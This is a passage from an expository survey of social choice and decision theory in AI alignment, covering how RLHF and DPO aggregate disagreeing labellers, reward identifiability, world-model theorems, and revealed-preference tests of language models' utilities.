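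The resulting algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger changes for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning with PPO. The models trained had at most 6 billion parameters.

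DPO also has the limits of the Bradley–Terry model. When the three groups' combined comparisons form a cycle, the best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards, so the policy keeps the reference model's odds between them.

### The voting rule inside the fit

When people disagree, fitting one reward function to their comparisons amounts to taking a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, which here is each response's average win rate against the others. The result assumes that the developer samples all pairs equally often and lets each response have its own score. It holds because, at the best fit, each response's average predicted win rate equals its actual average, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average.

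Suppose three of five labellers rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority ranks A first. If we remove C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. C is nobody's favourite and might be a clumsy paraphrase of B, yet including it changes which answer the system learns to give. This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that Procaccia and co-authors solve the problem by giving less weight to responses that have close neighbours. This method requires someone to decide what counts as close.

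Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also gain by lying. If A's three supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins.

A developer can change the voting rule without changing the reward model. If she replaces the five votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, the fitted model ranks responses by how many pairs they win, and A comes first with two wins.

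Borda count can also neglect a minority with a lot at stake, as in Aouad and colleagues' example. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which badly hurts the users who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method using only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even with unlimited data.

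The same problem arises when labellers apply different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which some labels recorded which answer was more helpful and others recorded which was less harmful. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on both kinds of label scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels. However, the model trained only on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions.

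To remedy this, they learned a range of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. This reduced the failure rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### When everyone agrees and the reward doesn't

Borda count satisfies unanimity, a Pareto condition which requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. But in practice a reward model can't score each response independently, because it also has to score responses that no labeller has seen. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, Bradley–Terry fitting and a wide family of similar methods can violate unanimity.

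In an example adapted from their proof, three quarters of the labellers give the two features weights of 1 and 2, and the rest give them weights of −2 and 1. Each labeller always chooses the response that scores higher by their own weights.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.40 |
| B | 1, 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.85 |
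| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers D to C, but the fitted reward puts C above D. The best-fitting weights are about 0.55 and 0.29. The second weight would have to exceed the first to put D above C, and that would make the predictions for the other pairs less accurate. C and D are so similar that putting them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit.

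For the same reason, this mistake would hardly matter to a user. The theorem shows that the method carries no guarantee, but it doesn't show that large violations are common. It also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the failure to richer reward models.

Ge and colleagues also consider pairwise majority consistency, which requires that if some available reward ranks every pair as the majority does, the method returns that ranking. Bradley–Terry fitting fails this requirement too, and the example of the five labellers shows that it can fail even without any restriction on the rewards. Using only the majority preference on each pair fixes this problem, but Ge and colleagues prove that any such rule can still violate unanimity when rewards are weighted sums. They construct a more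 complicated rule that satisfies both requirements.

Researchers have since looked for methods that are easier to train. Dong and colleagues report that suitable weights on the Bradley–Terry comparisons can enforce both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the axioms less often than ordinary fitting on synthetic and real data. These theorems constrain design for a developer who regards unanimity as essential, because they rule out the standard fit and point to replacements she can build.

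### Choosing without a single reward

Another approach is to learn a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Such a model can represent any pattern of majorities, including cycles, so it doesn't determine which response to give. The developer has to add a rule for choosing one.

One such rule is the maximal lottery, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends for language models. It assigns probabilities to responses so that no other assignment can beat it on average. For the three equal groups, it gives each response a probability of one third.

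The cycle can be uneven. Suppose 80% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A and B 20% each and C 60%. Against A, the lottery loses as much from the chance of drawing B as it gains from the chance of drawing C, and its gains and losses also balance against B and against C. Borda count ranks A first because A has the highest average win rate, 60%. The same comparisons produce a system that mostly answers C under the maximal lottery and one that favours A under Borda count.

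A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate the lottery directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two policies, which a policy wins by producing the response that people prefer. Training repeatedly adjusts a policy to do better against an opponent, which in self-play comes from earlier versions of the same policy. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty, this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The method can also use people's judgements directly, but people must then compare the responses as soon as the system generates them.

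Liu and colleagues think Nash learning may also help by preserving minority preferences. They prove that the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no response beats all the others, and that if rankings are random, such a winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. But if one response beats all the others, even by 51% to 49%, it gets all the probability, and the responses the 49% prefer get none. A small change in who uses the system can then reverse the result. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows this by varying the proportions of two language groups. Making a group's influence match its size requires a different rule, such as the one in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025).

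### How much welfare the comparisons can lose

We can also judge these methods by how satisfied their users are on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry model. A number k, the same for everyone, sets how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Average utility is Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

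Suppose k is 5 and there are many responses. About 2.5% of users get utility 1 from A and nothing from any other response. The rest get 0.01 from every other response and nothing from A. In any comparison with A, the few who strongly favour it balance the many who slightly oppose it, so every pair of responses splits 50-50. A is about 2.5 times as good on average as any other response, but no method can identify it from one anonymous comparison per person.

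The absolute loss here is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, so high distortion doesn't always mean that people are much worse off. Distortion is more useful for comparing methods. Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, Nash learning's worst-case distortion for k = 5 is also about 2.5, the lowest possible. The proven upper limit for RLHF is about 6.4. For large k, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about twice that of Nash learning.

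The gap can become much larger when the penalty limits how far the system may move. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response C, which the reference model almost never gives. The fitted rewards will be accurate about how A and B each do against C, but may put A and B in the wrong order. If the penalty keeps the system from giving C, it has to choose between A and B, where the fit is least accurate. The distortion of both RLHF and DPO can then grow exponentially with k, while Nash learning keeps its original guarantee. These examples require the compared responses to differ greatly from what the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses match the model's.

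A good average can hide bad results for some groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, develop a method that achieves the same limit within every group on a list chosen in advance, even if the groups overlap. In tests on people's coffee ratings and on synthetic ratings, the method reduced distortion in every group they evaluated.

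Collecting more than one comparison from each person may help as much as a new algorithm. With one comparison per person, a developer can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the different types of people. The developer can then choose between maximising average utility and favouring answers acceptable to everyone.

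### The case for one number

A reward model can be useful even if its predicted probabilities are wrong. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that it only has to rank responses correctly, and show that the Bradley–Terry model does so. A correct ranking is enough for a system that writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score. RLHF with a penalty also needs accurate reward differences, because their size determines how far the policy moves.

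Borda count also often ranks responses in the same order as average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild further condition. The assumption about departures is plausible when labellers make random mistakes about a question with a right answer. It fails in the Pell Grant example, where the departures are large for one response and come from an identifiable group.

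Some of the voting objections also depend on how developers collect the data. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF satisfies pairwise majority consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

A single reward function also requires fewer evaluations. Choosing the best of 128 answers takes 128 scores, while comparing every pair takes 8,128 judgements. Developers can add the score to other rewards, such as the result of an automatic check, although the sum, like any Markov reward, may not capture a goal that depends on earlier steps. Many users would also rather get the same answer each time they ask about a medicine than a randomly chosen one.

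A single reward is a reasonable choice when labellers mostly agree or differ only by mistake, and a poor one when they want different things. To find out which is the case, a developer can ask several people about the same pairs and check whether the odds around each cycle multiply to about 1, allowing for sampling error. She can't do this with only one label per pair. A product of 1 doesn't show that people agree, because a population split evenly on every pair also gives a product of 1, so she should also record who gave each label.

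## Whether the utility function is in the system or only in the description

A reward model is a file on a computer. A developer can open it, read off the score of any response and change the numbers. The utilities in the delivery robot's worked example (1, 0.7 and 0) only summarised its choices, and nobody needed to find them in its software. So "the agent maximises U" can be a summary of what an agent chooses, which philosophers call a behavioural reading, or a claim about what produces those choices, which they call a mentalistic reading. The utilities that researchers estimate from language models' answers can also be read in either way.

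The claim that U causes the robot's choices is more useful to an engineer than the claim that U summarizes them. If some part of the robot computes U and picks the route that scores highest, changing that part will change the robot's choices, and U will probably guide the robot in places where nobody has tested it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only the claim that U summarizes the choices. Training doesn't show that a system contains a utility function either, because a language model can learn to produce high-scoring responses without containing a copy of the reward model that scored them.

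### Rival descriptions of the same choices

The robot's choices fit maximising an average and maximising a product equally well. Lyle Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) makes a similar point about beliefs. Unless we assume from the start that the agent maximises expected utility, preferences that fit a set of probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

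Suppose the robot gives a dry road a probability of 0.7, and the utilities are again 1 or 0 for the shortcut and 0.6 for the slow road. Zynda's example multiplies every probability by 9 and adds 1, so certainty becomes 10, "dry" becomes 7.3 and "wet" becomes 3.7. These aren't probabilities, even on a scale of 10, because 7.3 and 3.7 add up to 11. But we can change the rule for scoring routes so that, for each possible result, we multiply its utility by the new degree of belief and then subtract the utility. The shortcut scores 7.3 × 1 − 1 = 6.3 and the slow road scores 10 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 5.4. These are nine times the expected utilities of 0.7 and 0.6, so the robot makes the same choices.

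A more drastic change, from *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, lets utilities depend on the weather. We now give the robot a probability of only 0.3 for a dry road, but multiply all its utilities on a dry road by 7/3 and all its utilities on a wet road by 3/7. The shortcut is still worth 0.7 and the slow road 0.6. The robot expects a dry road under the original description, but under the new one it expects a wet road and cares much more about what happens if the road is dry. Showing it a weather report wouldn't tell us which description is right, because both predict the same change in its choices. The paper treats the scale from 1 to 10 as another way of writing down the same beliefs, but treats the two accounts of the weather as different claims about the robot's psychology. That seems right, and it means an engineer who wants to know whether her robot expects a wet road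 has to look at more than its choices.

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare representing an agent as a maximiser to representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller. In their main example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but leaves his preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes that a certain plan would do so, yet he still acts to keep her safe. A representation theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and desires, because it uses only his preferences.

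Meacham and Weisberg argue that anyone who says no mind could be like this is assuming that the theorem's numbers describe what the agent really believes and wants. If that assumption is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it. People often act against what they know to be their own interest, and many would leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless. If it is a definition, people who violate the axioms have no utilities, and everyone else maximises theirs automatically, so there is no point in advising anyone to maximise utility.

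If "having a utility function" just means satisfying the axioms, then to predict that advanced AI systems will have one is only to predict that they will satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg say that the theorem is irrelevant for anyone who wants to show only that we should act as if we maximised expected utility. This is a fair criticism of philosophers who use the theorem to justify maximising, but it understates the theorem's value to designers, who can use it to turn a few judgements into a ranking of every lottery.

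### When a summary is enough

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that we need the behavioural one to say how agents ought to choose. One reason to agree is that, on the behavioural reading, advice to maximise expected utility is advice to keep your preferences consistent, which we can defend one axiom at a time. On the mentalistic reading, utilities are quantities in your head, so we also need a reason why you should maximise their average and ignore how widely they vary. The same division makes sense in engineering. A utility function that only summarises preferences is enough when a designer is dealing with her own preferences, but she may learn little about a machine from one.

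Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading even for description. People choose out of habit, on impulse or after long thought, and researchers have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. A theory that doesn't specify the mechanism behind choices can cover all these cases. Thoma also notes that the preferences in these models are about very specific things, such as drinking coffee in the morning on a day when you aren't late and there is enough left for your flatmate. A person who reaches for the coffee usually just wants coffee, so a separate attitude to this whole package probably didn't cause the choice.

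Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, accepts these benefits but objects that Thoma doesn't discuss what we lose by not examining the mechanism that produces the choices. We may lose very little if a robot will only ever work on the roads where its owner tested it. But if it is going somewhere new, two mechanisms that have produced the same choices so far may produce different ones.

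### Rewards that behaviour can't tell apart

Even if we know that a system maximises some reward, its behaviour may not settle which one. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy then earns the same total and is therefore optimal. They suggested choosing a reward under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a usable answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher, not the behaviour.

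Ng, Russell and Daishi Harada had shown a year earlier how to alter any reward without altering which policies are best. We give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot can drive straight from its depot to a customer for a reward of 8. It can also go via the bridge, where it earns nothing on arrival, and then earn 10 for the delivery. The bridge route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes it. We now choose potentials of 2 for the depot, 5 for the bridge and 0 for the customer's house, where the run ends.

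| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to bridge | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bridge to customer | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Depot straight to customer | 8 | −2 | 6 |

The bridge route is now worth 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the direct route 6. Both have lost 2, the potential of the depot, because the potential added when the robot enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. Someone who saw only the new rewards might think the robot's owner wanted it to visit bridges. Ng and colleagues wanted to speed up learning by rewarding progress, and proved that no other fixed addition to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policies for every environment and every original reward.

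In 2023, Joar Skalse and co-authors worked out which differences between reward functions a designer cannot detect from various kinds of data, even with an unlimited amount. The table gives some of their results. A "noisy" agent or judge makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often, at a rate the designer knows.

| Data | Differences it can't reveal |
|---|---|
| An agent's best actions | Any that leave the same actions best |
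| A noisy agent's policy | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of short parts of runs | None among steps that can occur |

Comparing short parts of runs reveals more because the potentials don't cancel if a run stops halfway. In the example, driving straight to the customer earns 8 more than driving only as far as the bridge under the original rewards, but only 3.5 more under the new ones. A noisy judge who compares these two trips will therefore make more mistakes under the new rewards.

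### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data makes the same behaviour optimal wherever the designer will use the reward. Shaping doesn't change the optimal behaviour in any environment, provided the discount stays the same. The zero reward is a problem even in the original environment, because a robot trained on it may do anything.

Moving reward between an action's possible results is harmless at first but can become dangerous later. Suppose the shortcut is dry on 80% of days and floods on the other 20%. A reward of 5 for a dry trip and −10 for a flooded one averages 2, as does a reward of 0 for a dry trip and 10 for a flooded one. The slow road always earns 1, so the robot takes the shortcut under either reward, and we couldn't tell which reward it has from any record of its choices between the two roads.

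The designer now uses the reward she inferred to train a second robot in a town where the shortcut floods on 60% of days. Under the reward that penalises floods, the shortcut averages −4, so the robot takes the slow road. Under the other reward, the shortcut averages 6, so the robot takes it and scores higher the more often it floods. Skalse and co-authors prove that if the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fitted perfectly in the old environment can give that action any average value in the new one.

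Asking someone to compare a dry trip with a flooded one would have settled the matter immediately. When we watch an agent, we see it choose between lotteries over outcomes, but we can also ask people to compare the outcomes themselves. A designer who expects conditions to change therefore has a reason to collect comparisons of outcomes as well as examples of good driving.

### Goals and mistakes

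People also make mistakes that aren't random, and then we have to infer their goals and their mistakes together. Suppose a courier always takes the shortcut, although it often floods and makes him late. We would probably say that he wants to be on time and underestimates the risk of floods. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered explanations that consist of a reward function and a "planner", which is a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. These three also fit the courier perfectly:

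- He gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what he does, and always picks the best action.
- He gets a reward of −1 for doing exactly what he does, and always picks the worst action.
- He has a reward of zero, and follows a fixed routine that ignores rewards.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because each of the three is almost as short as any explanation can be. Any explanation has to contain enough information to determine what the courier does, and these three add only a short fixed rule. The sensible explanation has to describe his wish for punctuality and his blind spot about floods, so it is probably longer. More observation doesn't help either, since all three fit his complete policy. Fernandez's test, which looks for the shortest program that predicts a system, has the same weakness if we use it to find out what the system wants.

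The difference matters when someone builds an assistant to pursue the courier's goals. If the assistant maximises the reward of 1, it repeats his mistake every day. If it maximises the reward of −1, it avoids the shortcut even in a drought. A reward of zero gives it no basis for choosing one action over another.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which neither behaviour nor simplicity can supply. We might assume, for example, that the courier was wrong about floods if he says so afterwards and regrets his choice. People make assumptions like this about each other all the time, and they often work, so the result doesn't show that we can never know what someone wants. A designer who infers goals from behaviour should state which mistakes she has assumed, because she would have inferred different goals from a different assumption.

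### Agents and devices

Perhaps we can at least tell whether a system has goals. In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau and co-authors propose comparing two ways of describing it. We can describe it as a device, by saying which outputs follow which inputs, or as an agent, by saying what it optimises. They start with a range of possible devices and a range of possible agents, calculate how probable each range makes the observed behaviour, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent. They illustrate the method with an object that moves around a small grid.

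Suppose we initially think an object is equally likely to be an agent or a device, and it then moves around a wall to reach a charging point. If its path has an average probability of 1 in 1,000 among the agents and 1 in 100,000 among the devices, the odds are now 100 to 1 that it is an agent. If it had gone straight into the wall and stayed there, its path would probably have had a higher average probability among the devices.

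McGregor and colleagues point out that this approach has to overcome their result that any deterministic policy can be made uniquely optimal. Given that result, optimal behaviour has no special features to look for. The object that walks into the wall is a perfect agent if its goal is to do that. Orseau and co-authors can avoid this by giving such goals a very low prior probability. That is sensible, but it means the result depends on which goals we find plausible. If every possible path had its own goal, and all these goals were equally likely, the agents would predict a path to the charger no better than a path into the wall.

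The beliefs we attribute to a system can also be misleading. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that has to succeed at least once in two attempts. The first attempt succeeds 90% of the time. If it does, only action A would succeed on the second attempt, and if it doesn't, only action B would. The agent can't tell whether the first attempt succeeded. It should always choose B, because the second attempt matters only if the first one failed. An observer who thought the agent just wanted its second attempt to succeed would conclude that it believes the first one failed, although that happens only 10% of the time.

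In this framework, goals and beliefs therefore can't be separated neatly. When McGregor and colleagues update the beliefs they attribute to an agent, they have to include the assumption that it hasn't succeeded yet, whether or not it has. They also say that the framework can't yet be used to determine which of the many possible descriptions is most natural, and they suspect that the answer has to do with limits on an agent's memory and computing power.

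### World models in capable agents

We can conclude more about an agent's beliefs if we assume that it succeeds at its goals instead of assuming that it is rational. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. This model is a set of estimates of how likely each action in each state is to lead to each possible next state. The agent receives its goal as an instruction, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and alert them". A goal can have up to n subgoals in sequence and can offer alternatives. The theorem assumes that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

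We can recover the model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often the shortcut floods. We tell the robot to make 100 trips and let it aim for either at most k floods or more than k. It must indicate its choice by its first action. If floods happen on 20% of trips, a robot that is good at reaching its goals will aim for more than k when k is 10 and for at most k when k is 30. It will switch when k is near 20, so we can infer that the probability is about 20%. We can do this using only the robot's policy, without looking at its software.

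For an event of true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.2, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.06. With n = 1,001, it falls to about 0.02. For an event with a probability of 1%, the limit at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability, so the robot may have learned nothing about such a rare event. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the model to check for accidents.

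The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, the probabilities don't change over time, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes anything irreversible. The agent must also look ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent concerned only with the next step puts no useful limits on the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. This is because its choices would be just as good if all its actions had the same effect.

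They tested a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random. It also shows that the theorem holds for less general agents, because the proof needs only goals built from two different subgoals.

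In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. Handling these changes is more demanding than reaching many goals in one environment. Suppose a warning light comes on whenever the shortcut floods. In normal conditions, the robot only needs to know that the two go together. If someone disconnects the light, the robot needs to know that the flood causes the light and not the reverse.

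Savage's theorem also attributes beliefs to an agent, but Richens and colleagues note that these needn't have anything to do with the real environment. We may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to a robot that moves at random. Their theorem excludes that robot because it couldn't reach the goals the theorem requires. It also doesn't rely on the von Neumann–Morgenstern or Savage axioms, which they say current systems don't satisfy. The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

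Recovering an agent's model of the world does not tell us what the agent wants, because the method requires us to specify the goal first. Inverse reinforcement learning can recover a goal, but only if we already have the model. A robot with false beliefs about floods will fail at many of the goals we give it, so its success can reveal what it believes. There is no similar test for the robot's own goals, because a robot that can follow every instruction needs the same knowledge of the roads whoever gives the instructions and whatever it would do without them.

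A designer might be able to use the two methods in turn. She could recover the robot's model using goals she sets herself, then use that model to interpret what it does when nobody has given it a goal. This would remove the uncertainty about what the robot predicts, provided it uses the same model in both cases. She would still have to decide which of its actions were mistakes.

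## Testing and training language models against the axioms

We can check whether a language model's answers fit a utility function, whether or not the model contains one. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every possible lottery, and a tester has only a finite list of answers. Some axioms, such as continuity, cannot be violated by any finite list. Suppose a model prefers a sure $20 to a gamble with a 95% chance of $30 and a 5% chance of $10, but prefers a sure $30 to the $20. It may be indifferent at some probability between 95% and 100%, as continuity requires, or it may refuse the gamble at every probability below 100%, which violates continuity. If it also refuses the gamble at 99%, both explanations remain possible.

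Economists also have to work with finite records, such as a shopper's purchases. Their "revealed preference" theorems determine exactly which finite records fit a utility function. Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that these theorems suit language models, because a tester can easily generate many artificial choices and doesn't need anyone to supply the right answers.

### Afriat's theorem

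Suppose a language model has $10 to spend on apples and loaves on each of two days.

| Day | Prices | Basket bought | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Apples $1, loaves $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Tuesday | Apples $2, loaves $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

On Monday the model could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining $2 on more food. If it always prefers having more, it strictly prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, its choice on Tuesday shows that it strictly prefers Tuesday's basket to Monday's.

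A buyer who chooses a basket of goods reveals that they like it at least as much as any other they could have afforded, and strictly more than any that cost less. Afriat's theorem (1967) states that a finite set of such choices fits a utility function that rises with the amount of each good if and only if the revealed preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

To find a utility function, we look for a number u for each basket and a positive number λ for the value of an extra dollar on each day. For any days s and t, they must satisfy

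u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s at day t's prices − budget on day t).

In the example, Tuesday's u minus Monday's can be at most −2 times Monday's λ, and Monday's u minus Tuesday's can be at most −2 times Tuesday's λ. The two differences add up to 0, but the two upper limits add up to a negative number, so no solution exists. Afriat proved that a solution always exists when there is no cycle.

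The theorem needs the premise that more is better. Without it, a utility function that gives every basket the same number would fit any choices, just as a reward function that is always zero fits any behaviour. We also have to treat two apples on Monday and two apples on Tuesday as the same thing.

### Near misses and easy tests

One careless purchase can create a cycle, so economists also measure how badly a set of choices fails. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction to which every budget can be shrunk so that no cycle remains. In the example the index is 0.8, because a budget of $8 would leave nothing over after buying the other day's basket. The index has a flaw when a basket costs exactly the whole budget. If Tuesday's basket had cost $10 on Monday, the choices would still have formed a cycle, but the index would have been 1, as it is when there is no cycle. Andrews proves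 that drawing the prices at random avoids such ties.

A high index means little if the budgets make it hard to fail. With a single budget, every choice passes. Suppose a model spends $10 at random at Monday's prices and again at Tuesday's, and can buy fractions of an apple or a loaf. A third of the baskets it might buy on Monday would cost less than $10 at Tuesday's prices, and a third of those it might buy on Tuesday would cost less than $10 at Monday's. The choices form a cycle only if both fall in these thirds, so the model passes 8 times out of 9 even though it has no preferences. If it faces each set of prices ten times, it passes only about 3% of the time.

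In 2023, Chen and co-authors gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. Andrews accepts that these tests were demanding enough for their purpose, but notes that they used only two goods and fairly few budgets.

### Coherence and scale

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested preferences between much more varied outcomes. They wrote 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and saw each pair in both orders.

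They then fitted utilities much as developers fit a reward model. Each outcome gets a bell curve of possible utilities, with its own average and spread. The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that a random draw from x's curve is higher than one from y's. If the averages differ by 1 and each curve has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

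These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Among three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' preferences formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas coin tosses would produce a cycle 25% of the time. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. The method of estimating utilities didn't guarantee this agreement, because it inferred the gaps between them from how often the model chose each option, without assuming that the model values a lottery at the average of its outcomes.

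Some of the fitted utilities described preferences that no developer had intended. GPT-4o's implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge as models grow, and that developers should measure and change these values directly.

### Wording and forced choice

A model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't report that two outcomes are incomparable, so the format can't test completeness directly. Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a substitute and found that larger models chose more consistently when shown the same pair again.

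Critics suspected that the format was creating some of the preferences, for example because a model might favour whichever option came second. A defender of the study replied that people also have to pick something when they are indifferent. If a model always picks the second option, showing both orders gives each outcome 50%, which the fitted utilities correctly represent as indifference. This is a good reply to the worry about order, but 50% could also mean a preferential gap. A tester could distinguish the two by slightly improving one outcome, as with the free breakfast in the holiday example, and checking whether the model now always chooses it.

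*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measures completeness by how much probability a model gives to disallowed responses. This can detect a tendency to refuse or change the subject, but not a missing preference when the model picks a letter at random.

Changing the question had a larger effect. The original prompt describes the options as observations about the state of the world. One critic reworded it, partly to make clear that the options were alternatives, and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The study's defender replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so we shouldn't expect the same utilities. Maurice defended his holiday plans in a similar way. If we always accepted this defence, we could excuse any inconsistency. The defender agreed that the models have no single utility function,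 and added that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates between lives much closer to equal.

Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions inside long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But a correlation over a wide range of outcomes can stay high even if a few outcomes with similar utilities change order, and the exchange rates between nationalities depend on such small differences.

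Surveys of models' cultural values raise the same question. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) tested whether the values these surveys measure belong to the model or come from the survey's design. They found significant limitations in the method and called for systematic checks.

### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different method to test whether newer models that prefer A to B also prefer an improved A to B, as they normally should. They took 100 of the original outcomes and gave each one three weaker and three stronger versions. They had the models choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. For a given alternative, a model passed if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

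When models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. But on average they passed the test against fixed alternatives in only 59.5% of cases.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
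| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

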